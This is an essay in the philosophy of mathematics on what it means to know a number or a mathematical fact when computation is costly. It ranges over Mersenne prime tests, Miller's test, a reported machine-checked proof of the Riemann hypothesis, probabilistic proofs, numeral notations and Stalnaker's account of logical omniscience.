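Even where the computation is manageable, having a method seems to differ from having used it. The status of the record prime p, 2^136279841 − 1, for example, changed within about a day. The run in Dublin used a Fermat test to the base 3, which showed that p was a probable prime, and the run in Texas used a Lucas–Lehmer test, which proved it prime. The Mersenne search then repeated the calculation with other programs and hardware before announcing the result on 21 October.

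The Lucas–Lehmer test applies to numbers M = 2^k − 1 where k is an odd prime. It starts with 4 and then repeatedly squares the current number, subtracts 2, and keeps the remainder on division by M. After k − 2 rounds the result is 0 if and only if M is prime. For 2^7 − 1 = 127 there are five rounds:

- 4^2 − 2 = 14
- 14^2 − 2 = 194, which leaves 67
- 67^2 − 2 = 4487, which leaves 42
- 42^2 − 2 = 1762, which leaves 111
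- 111^2 − 2 = 12,319 = 97 × 127, which leaves 0

So 127 is prime. The same procedure on 2047 ends with 1736 after nine rounds, so 2047 is composite.

For p, the Lucas–Lehmer test takes 136,279,839 squarings of numbers with up to 136 million bits, and the Fermat test takes almost exactly as many. The Texas run therefore did about as much computing as the Dublin run, but it settled the matter because there is a theorem that the Lucas–Lehmer procedure ends in 0 only for primes, and there is no such theorem for the Fermat test. The search runs the Fermat test first because Robert Gerbicz found a way to detect hardware errors during it with little extra computation. In a calculation this long, a faulty memory chip is a much likelier source of a wrong answer than a composite that happens to pass.

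With fast multiplication, the Lucas–Lehmer test takes about n^2 log n steps on a number of n bits, so it runs in polynomial time. Suppose knowing is purely a disposition, so that someone knows an answer if she has an efficient method that would produce it. Then we already know whether each untested Mersenne number is prime. Before October 2024, we would also have known whether p was prime, because Derrick Lehmer published the test in its modern form in 1930, and Durant would have spent a large sum on computing time to find out something already known.

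### Must somebody have run the computation?

One remedy is to require that the agent has carried out the computation. This gives the right answer for p, but like the stored list, it leaves out easy facts that nobody has worked out, such as that 83,190 is composite.

Running the computation doesn't always suffice for knowledge either. On 17 September 2015, a computer in the Mersenne search reported that 2^74207281 − 1 is prime, but a software fault stopped the notification, and nobody noticed until 7 January 2016. The project gives the later date as the date of discovery. It cites a precedent from 1961. Alexander Hurwitz read a printout from the end and saw that 2^4423 − 1 was prime a few seconds before he saw that 2^4253 − 1 was, so by the project's convention the smaller number was never the largest known prime.

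A budget handles most of this without a separate condition. If we allow a minute, a person with a laptop knows whether 2^127 − 1 is prime even if she has never asked, because the test takes a fraction of a second. On 10 October 2024 she didn't know whether p was prime, because that test takes far longer than a minute. After the Texas run she could look the answer up. The run mattered because it added a fact to the stored truths that made the answer quick to compute. A person who needs a day of computing to settle a question would say "I can find out" rather than "I know", and the budget roughly marks that difference.

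The lost notification is still a problem for this account. From September to January the answer was on the project's server, where anyone with access could have read it in seconds, so on a one-minute budget the project knew that the number was prime, though the project itself disagrees. Perhaps the relevant knowers are its members, and the result wasn't among their stored truths. But the same problem arises for one person, who may have a phone number written in a notebook she has forgotten she owns. Whether she could find the number within the budget depends on whether she would think to look there, which a count of computing steps doesn't include.

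### Miller's test

So far, every method that led to knowledge has rested on a correct proof. Gary Miller's test, published in 1976, separates doing the computation from being entitled to believe the result. It uses a fixed list of bases, which Rabin later replaced with random ones to produce the Miller–Rabin test. Miller showed that if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis holds, every composite number fails the test for some fairly small base. Eric Bach later proved that, on the same assumption, there is always such a base below 2 × (ln N)^2. So if N passes for every base up to that limit, it is prime, provided the hypothesis is true.

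For a number of 100 digits, the limit on bases is about 106,000, and a laptop can do that many tests in under a minute. Suppose someone ran Miller's test on such a number and it passed for every base. She could conclude that the number is prime if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. If somebody later proved the hypothesis, she could drop that condition without running the test again.

Other parts of mathematics have many results of this kind. *A consequence of the classical Lindelöf Hypothesis for the density of zeros* (2026) derives a statement about the zeros of a large class of functions from the Lindelöf hypothesis, which follows from the Riemann hypothesis. Its introduction already cites the proof announced in November 2026 as a reason to drop the assumption.

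A proof of Cramér's conjecture would help much less with p′, because nobody has an answer that the proof could support. The person who ran Miller's test already has an answer but lacks a good enough reason to rely on it.

This has no practical effect on known primes. Elliptic-curve methods prove a 100-digit number prime in much less than a second, without assuming any unproved hypothesis, and they are also faster than Miller's test on longer numbers. For R8177207, Miller's test would have to try bases up to about 7 × 10^14. At an hour per base, one processor would need about 80 billion years.

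### The proof announced in November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a mathematical argument. He released no conventional paper with it.

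Miller's test requires a version of the Riemann hypothesis that covers all Dirichlet L-functions, a family whose simplest member is the Riemann zeta function. A proof of the ordinary hypothesis, which covers only the zeta function, would not be enough. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland published a log of his checks on the evening of the release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists five main theorems, including the hypothesis for all Dirichlet L-functions. According to his log, all 175,187 files compiled without errors, the five theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and two independently written checking programs accepted the whole proof. Another run confirmed that all five theorems matched their intended statements. Lean's own kernel, the small program that checks whether each inference is valid, was still checking the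 exported proof.

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, issued a joint statement. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses "full confidence" in the proof and lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers used. It certifies the ordinary Riemann hypothesis and doesn't mention the generalised one. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports no change as of 26 November. So the theorem that matters for Miller's test has passed the checks in Sutherland's log but isn't covered by the joint certification.

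A checker can only show that a proof establishes its formal statement, so it matters who wrote that statement. In this case it was already in Mathlib, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the work behind it more than a year before. The checker itself can also have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs during 2026 and found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. In response, he wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is sound. In Sutherland's run, it accepted Alpöge's proof in a little over three minutes.

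In *Hurried Announcement*, Ravi Vakil (2026) posted a draft of a second proof, a manuscript on the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. Vakil reported that Brian Conrad had studied it for months and that it looked good so far, but he asked others to check it and fill any gaps. If the proof is correct, people will have an argument they can read.

The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands Alpöge's proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which also reported in early December that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize. In HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that a conventional paper is also a kind of code, which readers have to run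 in their own heads, and that they should come away with a deep understanding of why the result is true. For Alpöge's proof, a computer has run the code for him. He expects that an argument that passes such a strict check will satisfy him too, but he says he doesn't understand it yet.

Someone can know that a theorem is true without understanding why, and the person who ran Miller's test needs only that knowledge. She has good reason to trust the output if she trusts the checkers. Her knowledge then depends on testimony and on machines in a way that it would not with a certificate for 7,919, whose six rows she can go through herself.

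### Fallis and Easwaran on probabilistic proofs

If trust in a machine's report is good enough for the Riemann hypothesis, it is hard to see why fifty rounds of Miller–Rabin aren't enough for a prime. Don Fallis raised this question in *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997). Mathematicians refuse to count such evidence as establishing a result, yet they accept proofs with omitted steps, proofs so long that hardly anyone has read them in full, and proofs that depend on computers. Each of these carries some risk that the conclusion is false. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, runs to thousands of pages, and mathematicians widely treated it as finished in the 1980s although one part was missing until 2004. An error probability of 10^−23 is smaller than any honest estimate for a long proof. Fallis concluded that mathematicians have no good epistemic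 reason to reject all probabilistic proofs.

A correct deductive proof guarantees its conclusion, whereas a number can pass fifty rounds of testing, all carried out without mistakes, and still be composite. But a mathematician can't tell from her own point of view whether her proof is correct or contains a subtle error, so this guarantee makes no difference when we compare the evidence she has in the two cases.

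A better reply compares the test to a lottery. Someone holding one ticket among ten million can be almost certain that it will lose, but most people would hesitate to say she knows this before the draw. If they are right, high probability isn't sufficient for knowledge, however small 4^−t becomes. This shows at most that "know" is the wrong word for what the test provides. It doesn't show that mathematicians have reason to prefer a long proof with a greater chance of error, which is the preference Fallis challenged.

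Kenny Easwaran defended the mathematicians in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009). He calls a proof transferable if an expert can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps, without trusting whoever produced it. Incomplete and computer-assisted proofs can have this property, but probabilistic proofs lack it.

The number 2047 is composite, but it passes the Miller–Rabin test for 242 of its 2,046 possible bases. Someone could publish fifty of those bases as evidence that 2047 is prime, and a reader who checked each one would find no error. Such a list is evidence only if the author chose the bases at random and reported every result, which the reader has to take on trust. The certificate for 7,919 requires no such trust, because its table proves that 7,919 is prime however the author found the base 7, even if he tried a thousand others first.

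Alpöge's proof does well by this measure. Sutherland gives the commands for checking it, and a reader whose computer has enough memory can run them without trusting Alpöge or Claude. She does have to trust the checker and her own hardware. Her machine also checks the steps in her place, so how well the proof fits Easwaran's definition depends on how far "considering" can be delegated.

A reader can also choose fifty bases of her own and test R8177207 again. This gives her new evidence instead of transferring the old, but the distinction may matter little to her. In a 2011 reply to Easwaran, Fallis agreed that the goals of mathematicians as a community help to explain their methods, but argued that transferability doesn't explain why they reject probabilistic proofs completely. This seems right about individual knowledge. A person who chose the bases herself doesn't need anybody's testimony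 about how she chose them, so the lack of transferability gives her no reason to doubt the result, but it does give journal editors and people who keep lists of record primes a reason to ask for something else.

### Claims that carry their evidence

The certificate for 7,919 and the Lean file also both supply the evidence with the claim. Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets built a test for logical omniscience on this idea in *Logical Omniscience via Proof Complexity* (2006). A formal system for reasoning about knowledge is free of logical omniscience if, whenever it proves a statement of the form "F is known", F has a proof whose length is at most some fixed polynomial in the length of that statement. The idea is that a knowledge claim should be about as long as the proof behind it, to within a polynomial.

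Hintikka's model, in which the agent knows every logical truth, fails. "The agent knows F" is usually written as K followed by F, so it is only one symbol longer than F. If the shortest proofs of some family of logical truths grow faster than any polynomial, the claims to know those truths are far too short compared with the work of proving them. Nobody has proved that every proof system has such a family, but it follows from the widely believed assumption that NP differs from coNP. This means, in effect, that a logical formula with no counterexample doesn't always have a short, checkable demonstration that it has none.

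In the alternative, called justification logic, a claim has the form t:F, meaning that t justifies F. The term t records how the evidence fits together. If s justifies "A implies B" and t justifies A, then the combined term s·t justifies B. Suppose an agent gets from A to a conclusion Z by a thousand such steps. In Hintikka's notation, the claim that she knows Z is as short as it would be if Z were obvious. In justification logic, her claim contains a term with a thousand applications, one for each step. Anyone can take the term apart and reconstruct a proof whose length is polynomial in the length of the claim, so these claims pass the test. The agent can still have a justification for every logical truth in principle, but her claim will be long when the truth is hard to prove.

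In a 2009 version of the test, Artemov and Kuznets required that someone be able to find the proof of F in polynomial time, not only that a short proof exist. Justification logic also passes this stricter test.

Both versions apply to whole systems, so, like polynomial time, they can't classify a single case. The Riemann hypothesis takes one line of Lean to state, and the exported proof fills 61.6 gigabytes. The test doesn't apply to one sentence alone, even though this looks like the kind of mismatch it is meant to detect. The amount of work is also uncertain, because it depends on the shortest proof, not the first one found. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one unnamed team cut the 17 million lines to about 76,000.

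Pratt showed that every prime has a proof of polynomial length, and AKS provides a way to find one in polynomial time. A rule that compared only lengths would therefore allow claims of the form "N is prime" without evidence, so someone could assert that R8177207 is prime. If we asked for the claim in its full form, t:F, she couldn't give it. If the number is prime, a suitable t exists and isn't especially long by the standards of complexity theory, but no one can write it down.

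## What we know about a number too long to write out

Aaronson uses 2^(2^1000), the result of starting with 2 and squaring a thousand times, to show that a number can be known without being printed. The Sun will go cold before anyone could list its decimal digits, but Aaronson sees no reason to call it an "unknown power of 2". If we extend his criterion for known primes to this number, it counts as known, because a program can print the digits of 2^(2^n) in time polynomial in the number of digits. Nobody will run that program to the end for n = 1000, so we learn little from the criterion about what we can actually find out.

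### The two ends of the number

The number 2^(2^1000) is obviously even, but its remainder on division by 7 takes a little more thought. Successive powers of 2 leave remainders 2, 4 and 1 on division by 7, in a repeating cycle of three, so only the exponent's remainder on division by 3 matters. Powers of 2 alternately leave 2 and 1 on division by 3, and 1000 is even, so the exponent 2^1000 leaves 1. Therefore 2^(2^1000) leaves the same remainder on division by 7 as 2^1, which is 2.

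The last ten digits need a computer, or a very patient person. The last ten digits of a product depend only on the last ten digits of the numbers we multiply, so we can throw away everything else after each squaring:

- The first five squarings give 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and 4,294,967,296.
- The sixth gives 18,446,744,073,709,551,616, of which we keep 3709551616.
- The seventh leaves 1768211456 and the eighth leaves 3129639936.
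- The thousandth leaves 6379227136.

No number in the calculation has more than twenty digits. The calculation can also be shortened, because from 2^10 onwards the last ten digits of the powers of 2 repeat every 7,812,500 powers. Since 2^1000 leaves a remainder of 4,006,876 when divided by 7,812,500, 2^(2^1000) ends in the same ten digits as 2^4006876. We can compute those digits with 21 squarings and 12 doublings.

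Logarithms give the first digits of 2^(2^1000) and the number of digits. The method is easier to see with a smaller number, 2^1024. The logarithm of 2 to base 10 is about 0.30103, and multiplying it by 1024 gives 308.2547. The whole part, 308, means that 2^1024 has 309 digits, and the fractional part gives the first few, since 10^0.2547 is about 1.798. For 2^(2^1000), we multiply the logarithm by a number of 302 digits, which magnifies any rounding error by the same factor. We therefore need the logarithm to about 315 decimal places to get the exact number of digits and the first ten of them. A computer can calculate that many places in a fraction of a second. The number of digits is about 3.2 × 10^300.

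### A digit in the middle

Suppose someone asks for the decimal digit 10^300 places from the right-hand end. The squaring method would have to keep 10^300 digits at each step, and the logarithm method would need more than 2 × 10^300 decimal places. The visible universe has only about 10^80 atoms, too few to store that many digits. Nobody knows a way to compute the digit directly, so we can only guess, with about one chance in ten of being right.

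The digits of 2^(2^1000) are trivial to find in binary, where the number is a one followed by 2^1000 zeros. The difficulty comes from changing base. Similarly, 3^(2^1000) is a one followed by 2^1000 zeros in base 3, but its digits are hard to find in binary.

Theorists study the general problem using straight-line programs. Such a program starts with 0 and 1, and each line adds, subtracts or multiplies two earlier results. One line gives 1 + 1 = 2, and a thousand more lines, each squaring the one before, give 2^(2^1000). Since each extra line can double the length of the number, a short program can describe a number too long to write out. BitSLP is the problem of deciding, given a straight-line program and a position, whether the binary digit in that position of the program's output is 1.

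In *On the Complexity of Numerical Analysis*, Allender, Bürgisser and colleagues proved that BitSLP is hard for #P, the class of problems that involve counting a puzzle's solutions when each solution is quick to check. A fast method for BitSLP would therefore make it possible to quickly count the solutions of any such puzzle, and so to tell whether it has any, which would mean that P equals NP.

The proof hides the answer to a counting problem among the digits of a large number. Suppose that Ann can do jobs 1 and 2, Bob can do jobs 2 and 3, and Cal can do jobs 1 and 3. We want to know in how many ways each of them can have a different job. We give the three jobs the weights 1, 2 and 4, and write one factor for each worker:

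(Y + Y^2) × (Y^2 + Y^4) × (Y + Y^4)

Each term of the expanded product comes from choosing one job for each worker, and its exponent is the sum of the weights of those jobs. Three of these weights add up to 7 only if they are 1, 2 and 4. So the coefficient of Y^7 is the number of ways to give everyone a different job. If we set Y = 1000, the product is

1 001 001 002 001 001 001 000 000 000 000

and each group of three digits is one coefficient. The eighth group from the right belongs to Y^7, and it shows that there are two ways.

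With 100 workers and 100 jobs, a program of around ten thousand lines can produce the number, because each weight is twice the one before and squaring gives the next power of Y. The number may have more than 2^100 binary digits. If Y is a large enough power of 2, the count we want occupies a short stretch of them, so anyone who could compute any individual digit quickly could also compute the count quickly. Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that counting such assignments is as hard as any problem in #P, although methods like Edmonds's find a single assignment quickly.

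The theorem, like every result of this kind, concerns a family of questions, so it doesn't show that our digit of 2^(2^1000) is hard to find. If we write ten programs that each print a different digit, one of them prints the correct answer, though we don't know which.

*On the Complexity of Algebraic Numbers, and the Bit-Complexity of Straight-Line Programs* (Allender, Balaji and colleagues, 2023) also improved the best upper bound on how hard BitSLP can be. The bound places the problem in the counting hierarchy, a series of classes in which each level can count solutions using the answers from the level below. This is still far above anything feasible. The same techniques apply to computing single binary digits of √2 and π, though the researchers struggle to think of a practical use for the 10^100th digit of √2, for example. *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (2026) uses the BitSLP result to argue that the counting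 hierarchy also contains the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

Nobody knows a fast way to tell which of two straight-line programs produces the larger number, though this sounds easier than reading a digit. We can quickly test whether they produce the same number by running both while keeping only remainders on division by a suitably large random prime. If the numbers differ, the remainders very probably differ too. Comparing sizes seems harder because programs can subtract, and when two enormous numbers nearly cancel, we can't work out the leading digits of the difference from the leading digits of each. A fast way to compare sizes would also let us quickly decide whether the sum of the square roots of some given whole numbers is at least k, a question that looks like school mathematics.

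*On the Hardness of PosSLP* (Bürgisser and Jindal, 2023) gave the first non-trivial lower bound on the difficulty of this comparison, conditional on a conjecture about the complexity of polynomials. If the conjecture holds, a fast randomised method for deciding whether a program's number is positive would give fast randomised methods for every problem in NP. So someone can know that two numbers are different, and know the last ten digits of each, without any practical way to find out which is larger.

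It makes little sense to ask whether someone knows 2^(2^1000) without saying which questions she has to answer. We know its parity, its remainders, its divisors (all of them powers of 2), its length and its digits near either end, but not those in the middle. For p′, the first prime after the largest known one, we can probably give millions of digits from the left but not the last digit. By contrast, anyone who has the numeral 7,919 can quickly answer every question of this kind about it.

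### Which number is that?

Philosophers have asked why numerals have this advantage over other descriptions. The discussion began with Quine's example of Ralph, who may believe only that there are spies, or may believe that a particular person is a spy. In 1968 David Kaplan added the case in which Ralph believes that exactly one spy is the shortest. Ralph then believes that the shortest spy is a spy, but he still doesn't suspect anyone in particular. Only some names connect a believer to a particular thing closely enough, and Kaplan's main examples of such "standard names" were numerals.

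Heylen, in *The epistemic significance of numerals*, describes how Ackerman applied the test to numbers. A perfect number is one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. John overhears a mathematician say that perfect numbers exist, but leaves before hearing an example. He now believes that the smallest perfect number is perfect, but there is still no number that he believes to be perfect. There would be if he believed that six is perfect. Ackerman took Kaplan to allow every purely arithmetical expression as a standard name, which would make this case a counterexample, though Heylen finds Kaplan's text ambiguous.

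The description "the first prime larger than p" is like "the smallest perfect number", except that replacing it with a numeral takes far more computation. John can test the numbers 1 to 6 in a minute, while finding p′ takes millions of long tests. Ackerman's distinction concerns what John believes now, and the computational proposal adds how much computation he would need to believe more.

Saul Kripke called a name a "buck-stopper" if it leaves no further question of which number it names. Someone who hears "six" can't sensibly ask which number that is, as they could on hearing "the smallest perfect number". He saw computation as a procedure for finding out which number is the value of a function, so it stops when it reaches a numeral. His Whitehead Lectures appeared in print only after his death in 2022. In the published version, *Wittgenstein, Russell, and Our Concept of the Natural Numbers*,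 Kripke holds that for us the buck-stoppers are the decimal numerals and the number words that go with them. He thinks a proper notation should be "structurally revelatory". On this view, "7,919" shows how the number is built from thousands, hundreds, tens and ones, which is also how we conceive of it.

In *On the Buck-Stopping Identification of Numbers*, Kim (2021) accepts that decimal numerals have this property but argues that Kripke's explanation of it has counterintuitive consequences. Kim looks instead for an explanation in how we specify numbers.

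Heylen's explanation starts from the axioms of arithmetic. By the principle of induction, if 0 has a property, and the successor of every number with the property also has it, then all numbers have it. Heylen lets the property involve what someone knows. He then proves that names built from 0 and the symbol for "successor" behave as buck-stoppers, and that other arithmetical expressions do not. But if we write the principle with "x + 1" in place of "the successor of x", the buck-stoppers become 0 + 1, 0 + 1 + 1 and so on. The two versions are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, and Heylen acknowledges that we would still need a reason to prefer one of them. The proof therefore replaces a question about our choice of numerals with one about our choice of axioms.

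Long numerals are a problem for all these accounts. Kripke noticed this himself, prompted by Wittgenstein's remark that the result of a calculation has to be easy to take in. Tyler Burge observed that a reader must do some grouping and figuring to grasp a number from a 37-digit numeral. Shapiro, Snyder and Samuels (2022), in *Computability, Notation, and de re Knowledge of Numbers*, give the example of 602214090000000000000000, which most scientists would rather see as 6.0221409 × 10^23. They also mention the product of two sixty-digit primes, for which no notation helps, because all its 119 or 120 digits matter.

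The expression 2^(2^1000) makes it obvious that the number is a power of 2. The decimal numeral, if anyone had it, would give the middle digits, but a reader could spend a lifetime on it without learning that the number is a power of 2. So we can't say in general that the numeral identifies a number and the expression merely describes it.

### Tallies, binary, decimal and primes

In 1982, Stewart Shapiro looked for a condition on notations, because without one almost anything can be made computable. For example, we could give every sentence of arithmetic a code number, then rename the numbers so that even numerals stand for the codes of true sentences and odd numerals for all other numbers. To find out whether a sentence is true, we would only have to check whether the numeral for its code is even. But no algorithm can decide the truth of all arithmetical sentences, and the renaming doesn't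 give us one, because nobody can work out which numeral stands for which number.

Shapiro's remedy was to call a notation acceptable if an algorithm can turn the numeral for any n into the numeral for n + 1. This ties the notation to counting and rules out the cheating notation. It allows all four notations in the following table, which compares them for numbers of 100 decimal digits. The notation in the last row lists each number's prime factors in decimal.

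| Notation | Length of one number | Adding two numbers | Multiplying two numbers | Converting to decimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tally marks | at least 10^99 strokes | join the rows | copy one row for every stroke in the other | count the strokes |
| Binary | 329 to 333 digits | one pass with carries | about 110,000 one-digit products | fast |
| Decimal | 100 digits | one pass with carries | 10,000 one-digit products | nothing to do |
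| Prime factors | usually a little over 100 digits | multiply out, add, then factor the sum | merge the two lists | multiply out |

Converting a large decimal number to binary is fast. Converting it to tally marks is impractical because there would be too many of them, and converting it to a list of its prime factors is as hard as factoring. The list of factors is still acceptable in Shapiro's sense, since a machine with unlimited time can find the next number by multiplying the factors, adding 1 and factoring the result, though nobody could count this way for long.

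Shapiro and colleagues think it is right to leave such matters out. Theories of computation concern idealised people who never run out of time or paper. Without that idealisation, we couldn't even call the Ackermann function computable, because some of its values for small inputs are too long for the universe to hold. For an ideal counter, a row of tally marks is the clearest notation, since it has as many strokes as the number it stands for. This is a good reason to ignore limits on time and paper when deciding which functions are computable. But we can't use the same idealisation to decide what an actual person knows, because an agent with unlimited time would also know the middle digits of 2^(2^1000).

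If the amount of computation does matter, polynomial time is a useful cutoff for the notations in the table. It excludes tally marks, which are exponentially longer than decimal numerals. It also excludes Roman numerals, because they need ever more Ms. Shapiro and colleagues point out that 52^4 = 7,311,616 would begin with 7,311 of them. It excludes lists of prime factors too, unless someone finds a fast way to add with them. It keeps binary, decimal and every other fixed base from 2 upwards, because we can convert whole numerals between them in polynomial time.

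Considering computation time also helps with one of Heylen's objections. Rudolf Carnap had mentioned a merit of the basic numerals built from 0 and "successor": we can always prove which of two numerals stands for the larger number. Heylen replies that we can also prove this for any two expressions built from sums and products. That is true, but comparing decimal numerals takes only one pass from left to right, whereas no fast method is known for comparing straight-line programs. Computation time can't answer all of his objections, though. He also constructs clumsy names that put extra symbols around each step of counting, and those are about as easy to compare as tally marks.

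No such argument favours base ten over base two. A person who sees 1111011101111 will probably ask what number it is and be satisfied with the answer 7,919, even though she could have worked it out in a minute. Someone who has read binary for years wouldn't need to ask, and might find the decimal version less clear for some purposes. Ackerman thought that singling out decimal was open to the charge of ethnocentrism, and counted binary and Roman numerals as buck-stoppers too. Brauer (2021), in *The dependence of computability on numerical notations*, goes further and argues that a notation is acceptable if we can use it for what we want to do, so what counts as computable depends partly on our interests and abilities.

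It seems that computation explains why we write numbers in some base and training explains why that base is ten. For very long numbers, though, the choice of base also affects what we can compute. The fast method for converting between bases works on whole numerals, so we can't use it when the numeral is too long to write out. For 2^(2^1000), we can compute any binary digit we like, but only the decimal digits near the ends.

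### When a formula is an answer

The same problem arises when mathematicians want a formula for the number of arrangements of n objects that satisfy some condition. "The number of arrangements that satisfy the condition" is correct but useless, like "the first prime larger than p". A formula full of sums and factorials looks more like an answer but may be no more useful. In a short 1982 article, *What is an Answer?*, Herbert Wilf proposed that a formula answers a counting question only if evaluating it takes much less work than listing the objects and counting them.

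C. P. Willans had published an exact formula for the nth prime in 1964. It relies on Wilson's theorem, which says that a number j above 1 is prime exactly when j divides (j − 1)! + 1, where (j − 1)! is the product of all the numbers from 1 to j − 1. So the fraction ((j − 1)! + 1)/j is a whole number when j is prime and not otherwise. The square of the cosine of π times this fraction is then 1 for primes and less than 1 for composites. Rounding down gives 1 or 0. Adding these results for every j from 2 to i gives the number of primes up to i, which we can call c(i). The formula is then

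nth prime = 1 + the sum, for i from 1 to 2^n, of (n/(1 + c(i)))^(1/n), with each term rounded down

After rounding, the term for i is 1 if there are fewer than n primes up to i, and 0 from the nth prime onwards. The sum therefore counts the numbers below the nth prime, and adding 1 gives the prime itself. For n = 4, the terms for i = 1 to 6 are 1 and the other ten are 0, so they add up to 6 and the fourth prime is 7.

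For n = 100, Willans's formula has 2^100 terms, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that evaluated a billion terms a second would need 40 trillion years, and each term contains enormous factorials. A schoolchild can find the hundredth prime, 541, in an afternoon by crossing out multiples on paper. Every step in Willans's formula is correct, but by Wilf's test it is not an answer, because it is a search through all the numbers up to 2^n written as a formula.

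Partition numbers do much better. The partition number P(n) is the number of ways to write n as a sum of positive whole numbers when order doesn't matter. For example, P(5) = 7, because we can write 5 as 5, 4 + 1, 3 + 2, 3 + 1 + 1, 2 + 2 + 1, 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 or 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. Euler found a rule that gives each partition number from earlier ones:

P(n) = P(n − 1) + P(n − 2) − P(n − 5) − P(n − 7) + P(n − 12) + P(n − 15) − …

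Here P(0) = 1, and the sum stops when the number in brackets would be negative. For n = 10 we get P(9) + P(8) − P(5) − P(3) = 30 + 22 − 7 − 3 = 42. The rule looks less like a formula than Willans's because we have to compute all the smaller cases first. But computing P(1000) takes only about 34,000 additions and subtractions, while a list of the partitions of 1000 would have about 2.4 × 10^31 entries.

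In *Pattern avoidance is not P-recursive* (2015), Igor Pak and Scott Garrabrant point out that Wilf had used two notions of a formula, which later caused confusion. One compares the work of computing the count with the work of listing the objects. The other, stricter notion, now called a Wilfian formula, requires an algorithm that finds the count in time polynomial in n. Wilf's example of networks, or graphs, shows the difference. There are 12,005,168 different graphs on ten unlabelled points. A known formula finds this number by adding 42 terms, one for each partition of 10, which clearly takes less work than listing the graphs. But the number of partitions of n grows faster than any polynomial in n, so the formula isn't Wilfian, and no Wilfian formula for counting unlabelled graphs on n points is known.

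Pak and Garrabrant also warn that even when we have no good way to compute a number, its remainder may be easy to find. For example, we may be able to tell whether the number is odd or even. In *Complexity problems in enumerative combinatorics* (2018), Pak credits Wilf with pioneering this approach to counting and says that it has not yet become a research area of its own.

Time polynomial in n is a lenient standard when the answer is short. Listing primes up to the nth takes a little more than n steps, so by this standard the nth prime has a good algorithm, even if Willans's formula isn't one. But if n has 100 digits, the list is impossible to make, even though the answer would have only about 103 digits. *What is an answer?* (2018), which borrows Wilf's title, argues that we should consistently take the size of the output into account, and proposes a standard of time polynomial in the combined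 length of n and the answer.

Euler's rule still passes, because P(n) has roughly √n digits and the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of that number of digits. No known method passes for the nth prime. The rule for 2^(2^n) passes easily, since the answer is so long that even printing it in full counts as efficient. If we ask only for its middle decimal digit, the known methods fail, because the answer has length one and they still have to work through a number of digits that doubles each time n goes up by 1.

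## Knowing that 43 × 37 = 1591 without knowing the factors of 1591

Most people can work out that 43 × 37 = 1591 in under a minute. Aaronson's shortcut is to rewrite the product as (40 + 3) × (40 − 3), which is 1600 − 9. Far fewer could immediately name the prime factors of 1591. Yet the two answers contain the same information, apart from the easily checked fact that 43 and 37 are prime.

In the 1990s, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker used this pair of questions against a natural definition of knowledge, that someone knows the information she has if she can get at it easily enough. The person in the example can get at the information about 1591 when asked whether 43 × 37 = 1591, but not when asked for the factors. In a passage Aaronson quotes, Stalnaker asks, "Do you know what the prime factors of 1591 are or not?" A definition of knowledge should also cover people whom nobody is questioning,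 and then we have no reason to judge what they know by one question rather than the other.

### Having the information without being able to use it

Stalnaker himself thinks the person has the information throughout and only her access to it varies. Soysal's *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience* sets out the account of what knowledge does for people on which this view rests. Someone knows that it is raining if she is in a state that carries this information and can make her actions depend on it, for example by taking an umbrella. She needn't have any particular sentence in mind, so Stalnaker identifies the information with the set of possible worlds in which it is raining.

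Different sentences can then give the same information. In *Logical omniscience*, a 2026 blog post, Schwarz imagines walking around in a T-shirt and saying that he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. He knows that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, but he is missing a fact about the Fahrenheit scale.

Stalnaker treats mathematical ignorance in a similar way. Since mathematical truths hold in every possible world, they all give the same information, and everybody has it. But someone can lack the information that a particular sentence expresses a truth. A person who can't factor 1591 doesn't know that the sentence "1591 = 37 × 43" is true. Its truth depends partly on how people use the symbols, so it is true in some possible worlds and not others.

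But she does know how decimal notation and multiplication work, and these facts entail that the sentence is true. So in Hintikka's model, she also knows that it is true. Soysal calls this the closure problem, and Stalnaker addresses it by distinguishing having information from having access to it.

Schwarz describes explaining to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b is 10a + b, or 9a + (a + b). Since 9a is always divisible by 3, the number leaves the same remainder as a + b when divided by 3. He says she could not have replied to any step that she hadn't known it. (He thinks the same is true of a chess player who overlooks a checkmate although she knows how every piece can move.) If no step was new to the daughter, it is natural to say that she already had the information and that the explanation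 helped her to use it.

To describe access, Stalnaker, David Lewis and others suppose that a person's mind is divided into fragments, each containing the information she can use for certain tasks. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo represent this with an access table, which lists the information available for each purpose. In an example of theirs that Soysal reports, someone doing a crossword can't think of a six-letter word ending in "mt", although she would recognise "dreamt" at once. We can put her and the person in Stalnaker's example into one table:

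| Task | Information available for it |
|---|---|
| Answering "Is 'dreamt' a six-letter word ending in 'mt'?" | that it is |
| Finding a six-letter word ending in "mt" | nothing about "dreamt" |
| Answering "Is 43 × 37 equal to 1591?" | that "43 × 37" and "1591" name the same number |
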